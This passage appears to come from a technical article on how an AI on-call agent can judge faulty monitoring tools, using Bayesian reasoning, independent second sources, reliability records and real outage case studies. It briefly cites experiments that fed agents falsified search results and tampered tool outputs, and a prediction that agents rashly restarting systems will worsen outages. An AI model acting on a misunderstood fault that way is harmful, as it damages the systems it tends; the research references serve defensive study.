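How strongly a sign suggests a tool fault depends on the quantity being measured. An exact zero is very suspicious for a response time, because no real server answers in 0.000 milliseconds. It is less suspicious for a count of healthy replicas, since a real outage also produces an exact zero. A repeated value is no evidence of a fault in that count, because it can correctly stay at 12 for weeks. Timing can also mislead. If the team upgraded the metrics tool and the database in the same maintenance window, a jump just afterwards could come from either.

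Suppose the agent checks the readings from the previous three minutes. In a real outage, the replicas often fail one after another, so the count might go 12, 9, 4, 0. When a wrapper loses its data, the count usually goes straight from 12 to 0. If a gradual fall appears in 60 percent of real outages but only 2 percent of false reports, its likelihood ratio is 30. On an ordinary night, seeing a gradual fall raises the probability of an outage from 16 to 85 percent. A sudden drop appears in the other 40 percent of outages and 98 percent of false reports, so it lowers the probability to about 7 percent.

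An agent can multiply the ratios of several signs only if, under each explanation, one sign does not make another more likely. "The value is exactly zero" and "the value is the wrapper's default" may be the same observation in different words. Failed orders and customer complaints also tend to occur together, so the complaints add little evidence once the agent knows about the failed orders.

Several alarming readings from one tool can be evidence of real events or of a fault in the tool. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew analyses the case of Henry, who tells story after story about chance meetings with celebrities. McGrew assigns a starting probability of 1 percent to each meeting and to Henry being an extravagant liar. If a meeting happened or Henry is a liar, there is an 80 percent chance that he tells the story. Otherwise, he doesn't tell it. One story raises the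 probability of the meeting and the probability that Henry is a liar to about 50 percent each. A second story raises the probability that he is a liar to 99 percent and lowers the probability of the first meeting to 2 percent, because each story supports only one meeting, while every story supports the explanation that Henry is lying.

The metrics tool would be like Henry if it reported no healthy replicas, no traffic at an unrelated company site and a warehouse temperature of exactly zero. These events are unrelated, but one broken collector could produce all three readings. McGrew's argument depends on the meetings being independent. If the tool instead reported that the replicas, web servers and cooling in the same building had all failed, a power cut would explain all three failures, and the extra readings would make a real event more likely.

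### Where the model is too simple

In the basic model, a source is either perfect or useless, but real tools are often right most of the time, or right except under heavy load. Von Sydow and colleagues study a model by Eric Olsson in which reliability ranges from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). The agent keeps a probability distribution over these values and updates it after each report.

The choice of model makes a large difference to the example. If the agent began with no opinion about the tool and then saw 18 correct responses in a row, Olsson's model gives an average reliability of 0.95. On an ordinary night, "0 of 12" lowers that average only to 0.91, whereas the basic model lowers trust to 16 percent. The basic model estimates the probability that the tool is working now, while Olsson's estimates how often it is right in general, so an agent can reasonably conclude that a generally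 reliable tool is probably broken tonight.

Olsson's model also gives a lower probability of an outage, just under 2 percent, because it assumes that the tool errs equally often in both directions. The tool then falsely reports an outage in 5 percent of cases without one, compared with only 0.5 percent in the basic model. "95 percent reliable" is therefore too vague for this calculation. A builder should estimate separately how often the tool reports an outage when there is one and when there isn't, as in the pregnancy test.

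Both models lower trust in a source because its report is implausible. People do this too, and Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants at first trusted a source less after it supported an unlikely claim. Adjusting trust this way does not necessarily make beliefs more accurate. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow tested Olsson's model on simulated agents that each received ten reports from one source. According to von Sydow and colleagues, agents that kept adjusting their trust did about as well as agents that kept it fixed at 0.66, and slightly worse when the source was good. Hahn and colleagues again found surprisingly little difference in accuracy in the later network simulations.

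The agent should use its reduced trust in a tool for the decision at hand, but change the tool's long-term record only after somebody has established what happened. One reason is to avoid a feedback loop, in which a doubtful belief lowers trust in the tool and the lower trust makes the agent discount new evidence against the belief. Suppose the on-call agent saves its reduced trust of 16 percent as the tool's new reliability. The next night, after a risky change with *h* = 0.2, the tool again reports "0 of 12". The agent puts the probability of an outage at 42 percent instead of 98 percent.

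Real faults are also seldom random. For example, a wrapper that turns missing data into zero does so every time. In the basic model, getting the same answer from a second call to the same tool raises the probability of an outage from 16 to 66 percent, because an unreliable tool would rarely give that answer twice by chance. With the faulty wrapper, the second response adds no evidence, so the agent needs a reading from a source that does not share the fault.

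Some faults reverse the truth, as when a wrapper swaps the healthy and unhealthy counts. Olsson's model can represent a tool that is usually wrong, but simulated agents that started with moderate trust did not learn to recognise one. An agent with nothing to compare the reports with cannot tell consistently false ones from consistently true ones. Von Sydow and colleagues found that knowing the event's base rate helped the agents that adjusted their trust, but large errors remained in many conditions. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) conclude in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* that in some conditions no strategy helps. Testing a tool on known data is a better remedy than using a more elaborate formula.

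The basic model also assumes that the event does not affect the tool, but a single network failure can cause an outage and disrupt the tool. If *r* is only 0.6 during an outage but still 0.95 otherwise, the probability of an outage after "0 of 12" falls from 16 to 11 percent. The change matters more for reassuring responses, because the tool now fails to report 36 percent of full outages, compared with 4.5 percent before.

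Finally, an agent may start with *h* too low. If the shop has never had a full outage and the builder sets *h* to zero, the formula returns zero for any response. Multiplying the failure rates of single replicas has nearly the same effect. If each of 12 replicas is down 1 percent of the time, the chance that all 12 fail independently is 10⁻²⁴, but one bad configuration can take them all down together.

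Enough evidence can in principle overcome any prior probability above zero, as McGrew notes in the article on tall tales. Hahn and colleagues add that an agent's beliefs reach the truth even when it misjudges how strong its evidence is, provided that it correctly judges which hypothesis each piece supports and the pieces are independent. A single metrics tool may never supply enough evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 191, "0 of 12" makes an outage more likely than not only if *h* is above about 0.5 percent.

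The builder should therefore allow for events that are not in the records. If the agent has checked 1,000 times without finding a full outage, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, "0 of 12" means a 37 percent chance of an outage, up from the original estimate of 16 percent. Whether either figure is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

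## Getting a second reading that does not share the fault

An on-call agent that puts the chance of a real outage at 16 percent can't dismiss "0 of 12" or safely act on it, so it needs a second reading. The value of that reading depends heavily on whether a fault that made the first response false would also make the second one false.

### Events spread, faults mostly don't

Sensor networks have a version of this problem that is simple enough to calculate. *Distributed Bayesian Algorithms for Fault-Tolerant Event Region Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Krishnamachari and Iyengar, 2004) considers cheap sensors spread over an area, each reporting whether the concentration of a chemical is above a limit. A high reading can mean a leak or a broken sensor, and one sensor's reading isn't enough to determine which. Comparing it with readings from nearby sensors helps, because a leak reaches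 them together, while most sensor failures come from manufacturing flaws unrelated to location.

Krishnamachari and Iyengar turn this into a majority rule. Each sensor keeps its reading if at least half of its neighbours report the same, and otherwise reverses it, so a sensor with four neighbours needs at least two to agree. This threshold minimises the average number of errors if all the neighbours are in the same situation and each sensor is wrong less than half the time. The rule doesn't require the fault rate as an input.

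Suppose 10 percent of the sensors are faulty. A faulty one keeps its wrong reading only if at least two of its four neighbours are faulty as well, which has a probability of

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.052.

The rule therefore corrects about 95 percent of the wrong readings. It also reverses about 0.4 percent of the correct ones, when three or four of a working sensor's neighbours are faulty. In a network of 1,024 sensors, this leaves about 5 of the original 102 wrong readings and adds 3 new ones.

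Krishnamachari and Iyengar simulated a network of that size with one circular event. The rule corrected 85 to 95 percent of faults at fault rates of up to 10 percent, but it introduced more new errors than the theory predicts, mostly at the edge of the event, where a sensor's neighbours may lie outside it. The simulated faults were independent by design, so the test can't show how often real sensors fail together.

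The simulations also showed that packing more sensors into the same area improved the results, but that extending each sensor's comparisons to more distant sensors could make the results worse. A good second source is close enough for the same event to affect it, but separate enough not to share the same fault.

One collector reads all 12 replicas, so if it crashes, all 12 readings go wrong together. Their agreement therefore counts as only one vote. The voting rule would also fail in the other direction, because replicas often fail alone, and a single replica that correctly reports a failure would be outvoted by 11 healthy ones.

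### How much a second source adds

Suppose the agent also checks the load balancer, which passes customers' requests to the replicas and counts those that fail. In this example, the load balancer shows an outage in 95 percent of real outages and 1 percent of other cases. Of the 5,950 times that the metrics tool reported "0 of 12" in the earlier calculation, 955 were real outages and 4,995 were not. The load balancer would also show an outage in 907 of the real cases and 50 of the false ones, so a second reading that shows an outage raises the probability of a real one from 16 to 95 percent.

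That calculation assumes the load balancer is an independent reading, one that would not be wrong for the same reason as the first. If 60 percent of the false reports came from a fault that also makes the load balancer show an outage, such as a broken link that both readings depend on, the load balancer would confirm 3,017 of the false reports. Its agreement would then raise the probability only to 23 percent.

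| Share of false reports whose fault also affects the second source | Probability of an outage if it agrees | Probability of an outage if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 10% | 62% | 1% |
| 60% | 23% | 2% |

Even a small overlap in how two sources can fail makes their agreement considerably weaker evidence of an outage. Disagreement remains strong evidence against an outage, because a shared fault would make both sources report the same false thing.

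Adding more sources does not remove this limit. If 10 percent of the false reports come from a fault common to every source the agent can reach, every source will confirm the same 500 or so false reports. The probability of an outage then cannot rise above 66 percent, however many sources confirm the report.

A rough source can therefore be more useful than a precise one that shares the first source's faults. Suppose a second source shows an outage in 99 percent of real outages and only 0.1 percent of other cases, but shares 60 percent of the first source's faults. Its agreement would raise the probability of a real outage to 24 percent. Agreement from a source that shares none of those faults would raise it to 57 percent, even if that source showed an outage in only 70 percent of real outages and in 10 percent of other cases.

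### Calling the same tool again

The easiest second reading comes from the same tool, but it shares every part of the path that produced the first. Its value depends on how often a fault persists, that is, returns the same false answer on the next call. If *c* is that probability, the chance of an outage after a second "0 of 12" is

*P* = (950 + 5*c*) / (950 + 5,000*c*).

The 950 cases are real outages that a working tool reports both times. If a fault persists 10 percent of the time, *P* is 66 percent. If it persists 80 percent of the time, *P* is 19 percent, barely more than before the second call.

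Repeating the call helps if the fault has a new chance to clear each time. With *c* at 0.8, ten more identical responses would raise the probability to about 64 percent. But with the wrapper that turns missing data into zeros, *c* is 1, and the probability stays at 16 percent no matter how many times the agent repeats the call.

Most tools can have both lasting faults and brief glitches. If each causes half of the false reports, repeating the call can rule out a glitch but can't raise the probability that the anomaly is real above 28 percent. An agent that sees "0 of 12" five times may have ruled out only a glitch.

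A different answer on the second call is much more informative. If the tool returns "12 of 12" three seconds later, either it was wrong at least once or all the replicas recovered in three seconds. Replicas usually take longer than that to restart, so a tool error is more likely. In the basic model, a tool that contradicts itself is unreliable and its reports carry no information, so the probability of an outage returns to its starting value of 0.1 percent. The agent shouldn't treat "12 of 12" as proof that there is no outage, since it came from the same tool.

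One repeat call is usually worth making because it costs little and catches brief faults, such as the temporary ones in ToolMaze.

### Tracing what two readings share

To find a common cause, a builder can write down the path each reading takes from the replicas to the agent and look for parts that appear in both paths.

| Second reading | Shared with the metrics tool | What it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
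| The same query again | Everything | Whether a brief glitch produced the zero |
| The team's dashboard | The collector and the stored readings | Whether the agent's wrapper changed the number |
| A status command sent to each replica | Possibly the network and the agent's login | Whether the database program is running |
| The load balancer's error count | Possibly the network | Whether requests reach working replicas |
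| A test purchase from outside the company | Very little | Whether customers can buy, but not how many replicas are up |

If the collector has crashed, the dashboard's graph is missing the same data as the agent's response. The dashboard is easy to overrate as a second source because it looks like a different tool, has its own address and may show a detailed graph.

The agent can also introduce the same fault into both readings. If it takes a wrong cluster name from the alarm and uses it in both the metrics query and the status command, it will get two accurate readings of the wrong cluster. It should look up the name separately for the second reading, for instance by tracing the shop's public address to the database. The same problem arises in web searches, where five articles may all repeat one press release.

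Separate copies of a program can still interfere with each other if they write to the same record. Amazon's database service DynamoDB used three copies of a program to update its DNS records, which tell other computers where to find the service. The copies ran in three locations, which protected the service against the loss of one location. AWS describes them as fully independent, but all three wrote to the same record. On October 19, 2025, a delayed copy replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which had finished applying the newer plan, then deleted the old plan as out of date. This left the record empty, and the automation could not repair it.

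A builder can do this tracing before an incident and give the agent a list of second sources, noting which parts each one shares with the original source. Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiment suggests the list is useful, because a warning about a doubtful response helped agents only when it named other tools to try.

### When everything fails at once

A report that one of 12 replicas has failed is easier to believe than a report that all 12 have, because single failures are common and few tool faults look like them. Full outages are rare, and a crashed collector can easily look like one. Suppose each replica is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Exactly one is then down about 11 percent of the time. If only 1 percent of quiet faults produce "11 of 12" healthy, that response is correct in more than 99 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for "0 of 12".

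So when everything one observer watches seems to fail at once, a fault in the observer is a leading explanation. The agent also has to look for a real event that could affect everything, such as a power cut or the bad configuration from the earlier example. Three widely used systems apply this reasoning automatically, with fixed thresholds.

Kubernetes runs programs on a cluster of machines called nodes. When a node stops reporting that it is ready, Kubernetes can evict its programs so that they can start on other nodes. The normal pace is one node every 10 seconds (Huawei Cloud, *Node Eviction Rate*). Kubernetes treats a zone, a group of nodes that usually share a location, as unhealthy when at least 55 percent of its nodes are not ready (AWS, *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*). Evictions then stop in small clusters and slow down in large ones (Huawei Cloud, *Large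 Cluster Threshold*). The default boundary between small and large is 50 nodes, and the slower pace is one node every 100 seconds (Huawei Cloud, *Secondary Node Eviction Rate*).

If the nodes are running and only their reports are missing, the rule prevents Kubernetes from moving many working programs. But if a cluster of 100 nodes in one zone really loses 60, evicting them all takes 100 minutes instead of 10. In a cluster of 40 that loses 30, the programs on the dead nodes don't move while the zone remains unhealthy. Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes raises the cluster size at or below which evictions stop from 50 nodes to 100,000, so an unhealthy zone stops them in practically every cluster.

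Envoy distributes requests among servers and normally uses only those its health information lists as available. If fewer than half are available, it disregards that information and sends requests to either all the servers or none, depending on its configuration. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that it does this because each server that drops out adds load to the others, which may bring them down too. With 5 of 12 servers left, each would have to carry 2.4 times its normal load.

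Sending requests to all 12 servers keeps the working ones in use if the health information is wrong, but sends 7 in 12 requests to failed servers if it is right. Sending requests to none protects servers that are close to collapse, but also rejects requests that might have succeeded. Envoy can avoid this choice if a backup group has enough healthy servers, because it moves traffic there first.

A rule that treats widespread failure as a sign of bad health data doesn't suit a system in which most members normally fail the check. *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks* (Lazovskiy, 2023), a question on Envoy's user forum, describes such a system, a database with one master and several standbys. Envoy kept sending connections to servers that had failed their checks, even after Lazovskiy stopped the database on one of them. In a reply, Stephan Zuercher suggested that the panic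 threshold was responsible and recommended setting it to zero.

Eureka is Netflix's directory of running programs, and each copy of a program is supposed to send it a heartbeat every 30 seconds. DZone's *The Mystery of Eureka Self-Preservation* explains that when the heartbeats received in the last minute fall below 85 percent of the expected number, Eureka enters self-preservation mode and keeps silent copies on its list. With 12 copies, the expected number is 24 heartbeats a minute, so the threshold is 20.4. One silent copy leaves 22 heartbeats, which is still above the threshold, but two leave 20, which triggers the mode.

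Other programs can still find copies that are running but whose heartbeats are getting lost, but they also keep calling copies that have crashed. In *Instances not being removed from Eureka* (2013), a user reported that a copy stayed on the list for hours after its machine had shut down, instead of disappearing after about 90 seconds as expected. A Netflix engineer replied that self-preservation could be the cause in a system with only a handful of copies. By the formula, a single failure triggers self-preservation in any system with six or fewer copies.

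The three rules react differently to the same number of silent members. The table assumes that the Kubernetes nodes are in one zone and that Envoy has no backup group.

| Reported down, out of 12 | Kubernetes | Envoy | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evicts its programs | Uses the other 11 | Removes it from the list |
| 2 | Evicts their programs, one node at a time | Uses the other 10 | Keeps both on the list |
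| 7 or more | Stops evicting | Uses all 12 or none | Keeps them all on the list |

Each of these systems is built to favor one mistake over the other, without checking whether the failure is real. It does this in the same way whether or not a risky change has just been made. An on-call agent can do better by looking for a second reading and taking recent changes into account.

### Two outages that misled observers

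AWS's network load balancers had no effective limit of this kind in October 2025, when health checks took working capacity out of service. The fault was in the checking system. It had brought new servers into service before information about how to reach them had spread through the network, so some checks of healthy equipment failed. As the checks fell behind, they triggered an automatic failover, which stopped directing traffic to entire groups of equipment. The remaining capacity was not always enough for customers' traffic.

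AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover, which returned the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. The company later announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Comparing the health checks with customers' own traffic might have exposed the fault earlier, since that traffic took a different route and could still succeed through equipment the checks had marked as failed.

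The same disruption defeated a safeguard in the AWS Support Center, where customers report problems. The Support Center was designed to bypass the system that supplies account information if requests to it failed. This time the system responded with invalid information, which the bypass was not designed to handle, and the Support Center locked out legitimate users for almost three hours.

On November 18, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, saw real failures but at first suspected the wrong cause. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to a database's permissions at 11:05 UTC made a query return duplicate rows. The query built a file for the company's bot-detection system, and the duplicates made the file too large for the software that read it. That software crashed, and websites across Cloudflare's network began returning errors.

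Cloudflare's network kept recovering, so the failure did not look like an internal fault. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change. Good and bad files alternated until the change had reached every part. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's infrastructure, coincidentally went down too, which led some engineers to suspect that an attacker was targeting both.

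Their inference was reasonable. Suppose that 2 percent of large outages at such a company come from attacks, that one attack in ten also takes down the status page, and that the page is otherwise down 0.1 percent of the time. The page is then 100 times more likely to be down in an attack than in another outage, so finding it down raises the probability of an attack from 2 to 67 percent. Independent systems rarely fail together by chance, but over many incidents it will sometimes happen.

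Other evidence suggested an internal cause. The change had gone out 23 minutes before the first errors reached customers, and the five-minute rhythm matched a scheduled internal job. The monitoring company ThousandEyes also observed the outage from outside Cloudflare. Its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (2025) describes the errors as a sign of failed processing on the servers, not of broken network connections. That narrows the possible causes but doesn't rule out an attack, which can also overwhelm servers. Cloudflare's engineers began investigating at 11:32, were confident by 13:37 that the file was the trigger, and had most traffic flowing again at 14:30.

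### Three sensors and a bad rule

Independent readings are useful only if the agent combines them correctly. On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising over the Indian Ocean towards Perth when it suddenly pitched nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces this to a fault in one of three units that measured, among other things, the angle at which air meets the wings. The other two worked normally throughout the flight.

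One unit was sending spikes (brief, wildly wrong values) and marking them as valid. It had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The flight computers compared the readings from all three units and, when the readings agreed, used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers ignored the current readings and used a previously stored value for 1.2 seconds.

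This worked for a single spike, which ended within the 1.2 seconds. It could not handle a second spike that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the remembered value expired. The computers responded to the false angle by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

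The correct information was available the whole time. When two of three readings are good, the median always falls within their range, however wrong the third is. For example, the median of 2, 2 and 50 degrees is 2. A median still may not have been the better rule for the whole aircraft, because designers also have to consider two units failing together. Airbus later redesigned its method, which had led to a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours.

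An agent's software can make the same mistake with a rule such as "if the metrics tool and the load balancer disagree, wait 30 seconds and use the metrics tool again". That rule assumes that any fault will clear within 30 seconds. Reviews, tests and simulations had not revealed the weakness in the Airbus system, so a builder should test a rule for combining readings with faults that repeat at different intervals, especially the rule's waiting time.

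### When both readings are right

Two sources can also disagree when both are correct. The replicas may answer a health check in two milliseconds while their disks are so slow that customers' queries time out. The metrics tool then correctly reports that 12 of 12 pass the check, and the load balancer correctly reports that most requests fail. Engineers call this a gray failure, which means the system is partly broken in a way that only some observers can detect.

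At the time of its outage, Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its traffic software to a newer one. The newer version returned errors, while the older one kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. An observer that counted only errors would have found nothing wrong with the older version, but customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors.

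The "0 of 12" reading could have a similar explanation. If the link between the monitoring system and the replicas breaks, the collector can't reach any of them, while customers continue to place orders over other links. "0 replicas healthy" would then be false. A wrapper that instead returned "the collector reached 0 of 12 replicas" would give the agent a correct reading and show it where to look next.

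Before it decides which of two sources is broken, the agent should compare what each one measured, from where, and when. It can then look for a single state of the system that would make both readings true. In the first example, slow disks would make both true, and the agent could test for them by sending one real query to one replica. If the agent instead applied the likelihood ratios from the load balancer example, it would be assuming that both readings measure the same thing.

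### Diagnosis agents and missing evidence

How well agents find and combine such evidence depends partly on which sources they can use. RCLAgent, for instance, could not observe faults in machines that produced no traces, and more traces would not have shown them either. Logs or load readings from those machines would have been a better second source, even if less detailed.

An agent may be able to notice that a source is missing, but wrong readings are harder to detect if every available source repeats them. This may partly explain why telling the agent to check conflicts by making further calls helped so little in Yang and colleagues' experiment with falsified search results, since an instruction to double-check can't supply an independent source.

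An on-call agent can also spoil its own evidence by acting too soon. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts incidents in which agents try to fix a problem they don't understand and make it worse. People would then have to make sense of the original fault and the agents' actions together. Hochstein offers this as an opinion, without data on how often it happens. In the shop, for example, if the agent restarts all 12 replicas because of a false "0 of 12", the load balancer will soon report an outage as well. That reading will be correct, but because the restart caused the outage, the agent can't use it to check the first report.

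## Keeping a record of each tool's reliability

The calculations for "0 of 12" assumed that the metrics tool was reliable 95 percent of the time. The software around an agent can estimate that figure from the tool's past results and update it after each new one. But tools change, so old results may not reflect how reliable a tool is now.

### From past results to an estimate

A simple formula comes from online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, calculate a trader's reputation from the amounts of good and bad feedback. For a tool with *s* correct results and *f* wrong ones, the estimated probability that the next result is correct is

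(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

Each tool's record starts with one correct result and one wrong one, so an unused tool is rated 50 percent reliable. After seven correct results and one wrong one, the estimate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent. Olsson's model gives the same estimate for an agent that starts with no opinion.

The percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. One correct and one wrong result give 50 percent, and so do 100 of each. In the first case the true reliability could plausibly be from 9 to 91 percent, and in the second from 43 to 57 percent, so the software should store the counts of both correct and wrong results. Agents that share a tool can add their counts together, as long as each result is included only once. If two agents read the same false "0 of 12" from a shared cache, it counts as one wrong result.

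### Discounting old results

The formula treats a tool's reliability as fixed, which ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call a static model. Suppose the metrics tool returns 50 correct results, then breaks and returns five wrong ones. The estimate is still 51 ÷ 57, or 89 percent. The estimate would fall below 50 percent only after 51 wrong results in a row.

Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1. Before each new result, the software multiplies both counts by this factor, so older results count for less. With a factor of 0.8, the 50 correct results add up to *s* ≈ 5, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on approaches 5. The five wrong results then reduce *s* to 5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 1.64 and raise *f* to 3.36, which gives

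(1.64 + 1) / (1.64 + 3.36 + 2) ≈ 38 percent.

The same discounting also makes the estimate overreact to a single bad result:

| Factor | After 50 correct results | Then 1 wrong result | Then 5 wrong results in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 98% | 96% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 71% | 38% |

A tool that is right 95 percent of the time returns a wrong result about once in 20 calls. With a factor of 0.8, each error lowers the estimate to 71 percent or less, and ten correct results in a row bring it back to about 84 percent. The estimate can never exceed 86 percent because the record never holds more than the equivalent of five results. With a factor of 0.95, the record can hold the equivalent of about 20, which suits a tool that seldom breaks.

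Instead of choosing one factor, a builder can keep two records, one slow and one fast. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of how models adapt to changing conditions, warns that a summary of average reward may miss a sudden reversal, while a summary of the latest change may lose an older pattern that will return. If the slow record of the metrics tool is at 89 percent and the fast one is at 38, the gap suggests that something changed recently.

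Discounting per result also has no effect on the estimate for a tool that nobody has called in three months. For rarely used tools, the software can apply the discount factor once a day instead. Both counts then shrink towards zero, and the estimate moves back towards 50 percent.

### Which results to count

*AnyAct* (2026) describes a system that records how well an agent's tools work and uses the record to choose which ones to offer the agent. In one benchmark, a web search tool had failed on all 38 of its recorded calls because its provider limited the number of requests. For a task about the day's AI news, the system used this record to lower the tool from first to eighteenth in its ranking, and the agent could choose only from the top 15. The agent instead used tools from several news sites and finished without a failed call.

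Those failures were easy to count because they came with warnings. The same procedure would give an almost perfect record to a tool whose faults never produce warnings. The software should therefore leave unchecked responses out of both counts.

Disabling a bad tool can help more than warning about it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents that benefited from a tool's accurate responses could do worse with persistently misleading ones than with no feedback from the tool. But the software has to keep testing a disabled tool, because without new results its reliability estimate stays low even after somebody repairs it.

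### A separate record for each kind of query

Suppose the team checks 630 responses from the metrics tool:

| Kind of query | Correct | Wrong | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current number of healthy replicas | 588 | 2 | 99% |
| Average load over a week | 12 | 28 | 31% |
| Both together | 600 | 30 | 95% |

The combined estimate is wrong for both kinds of query. If the base rate and the share of faults that produce a zero are the same as before, "0 of 12" means a 16 percent chance of an outage under the combined reliability estimate of 95 percent, but a 66 percent chance under the separate record for replica counts.

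One of Chu and Huang's scenarios tests whether models make this distinction. A partner schedules jobs in two areas, and a software change partway through affects its performance in only one of them. Results from the other area provide no evidence about the affected one. A record therefore also needs to start afresh, or at least lose most of its weight, when the tool's version changes. Otherwise, an agent may keep relying on out-of-date experience. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, at most 6 percent of runs by agents with such experience searched the documentation before using the tool again after an earlier success.

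Even within one kind of query, almost all of the 588 correct responses will have been "12 of 12", so they provide little evidence about how often a report of zero is right. The software should store the reported number alongside the true one, so that the team can check whether the tool's earlier reports of zero were right.

Narrow records have little data at first, so a builder can give a new kind of query a small starting record based on the tool's overall performance, such as nine correct results and one wrong one. The estimate then starts at 83 percent and falls to 59 percent after five more wrong results.

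### Known-answer queries

The earlier test with a cluster known to have 5 of 8 healthy replicas can run continuously. The shop could keep a small test cluster and change the number of running replicas on a schedule. Every five minutes, the software queries the metrics tool for that number and compares the response with the schedule. A tool that returns an old copy fails the check when the number changes. A wrapper that turns missing data into zeros fails it whenever the true number isn't zero.

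If the tool passed its test at 3:07 and reported "0 of 12" at 3:10, any fault that affects both clusters must have begun in those three minutes. The test misses faults that affect only the live database, so it should follow the same path as the real query as far as possible.

Other tools need different tests. For a code runner, the team can have it multiply two random numbers and check the result with ordinary code. This test would catch the altered code runner in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which multiplied results by a fixed factor. For a search tool, the team can publish a page with a code word that changes every day and search for that word.

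These results need a separate record because one query every five minutes adds 288 results a day, enough to swamp the few real responses the team has checked. A good score on easy questions also proves little about how a tool will handle hard ones, or about whether a source is behaving well now only to be trusted later.

### Scoring sources when nobody knows the truth

Often an agent has no known correct answer to check a response against, only other sources that disagree. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) covers methods that jointly estimate which values are true and how reliable each source is. TruthFinder, an early example, handles cases such as online bookshops that list different authors for the same book.

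A simple version works by repeated voting. Suppose the on-call agent looks up four facts about the database in three places:

| Fact | Deployment log | Inventory page | Team wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replicas | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Database version | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Backup site | Dublin | Frankfurt | Dublin |
| Health check timeout | 5 s | 3 s | 2 s |

In the first round, every source has one vote. The winners are 12 replicas, version 16 and Dublin, and the vote on the timeout is a three-way tie. The software then uses the formula for *s* and *f* to score each source against the three winners. The log matches all three and gets 80 percent, the inventory page matches two and gets 60 percent, and the wiki matches one and gets 40 percent.

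In the second round, these scores weight the votes. The first three winners stay the same, and 5 seconds wins the tie, with a weight of 0.8 against 0.6 and 0.4. Scoring the sources against all four winners gives 83, 50 and 33 percent. Another vote changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

The scores measure agreement with the other sources. If most of them are wrong about the same facts, the procedure will settle on false values and give the best score to a source that repeats them.

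Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google used truth discovery to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages from 2.8 billion facts (*Knowledge-Based Trust*, 2015). A program had extracted the facts, so an error could come from the page or the program, and their model estimates the two kinds of error separately. An agent's record should likewise separate a tool's errors from those of the wrapper around it. If a monitoring system correctly returns nothing and the wrapper writes 0, the monitoring system's score should not fall.

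### Copied sources

Suppose an onboarding guide and a support chatbot both take their information from the wiki. Each of the wiki's values now gets three votes, so 10 replicas, version 15, Dublin and 2 seconds win. The wiki and its copies match all four winners and score 83 percent each, while the log falls to 33 percent and the inventory page to 17 percent. In the next round, "10 replicas" wins by a weight of 2.5 to 0.5, so repeating the vote makes the error worse.

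This also happens with news. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites two false reports that spread across many sources, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a story about a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, therefore treat dependence between sources as part of the problem of finding the true value. The best evidence of copying is a shared mistake. Two good sources will often agree on the truth, but they rarely make the same error by chance. Suppose each source is wrong about 20 percent of facts, each fact has ten equally likely wrong values, and a copier copies everything:

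| Two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct value | 64% | 80% | 1.25 |
| The same wrong value | 0.4% | 20% | 50 |
| Different values | 35.6% | 0% | 0 |

To use this table, the software has to identify which values are wrong, but in the vote above the copies have already made the wiki's errors look correct. The wiki and the guide therefore appear to share four correct values, which gives a combined ratio of 1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4. If the probability of copying was 10 percent to begin with, this raises it only to 21 percent. But if somebody counts the replicas and finds 12, one of the shared values turns out to be a mistake. The ratio is then 50 × 1.25³ ≈ 98, and the probability of copying is 92 percent. Once the software counts the wiki, the guide and the chatbot as one source, the log leads again.

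Two people can easily make some mistakes independently, without one copying the other. If the database's default timeout is 2 seconds, each could have written that value down without checking it. The ratio for that value would be much lower than 50.

### Whether agents learn which tools to trust

A language model can also judge a tool's reliability from the results in its context. Ye (2026) tested this in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, using a method from psychology in which a rule changes without notice. The agents had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and the other two returned a failure message. The working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of 90.

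The table compares what happened after turn 40 when the group of working tools stayed the same with what happened when it changed to a group that had never worked before. A turn counts as complete if the agent called at least one working tool and met the task's other requirements.

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, new group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% |
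| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
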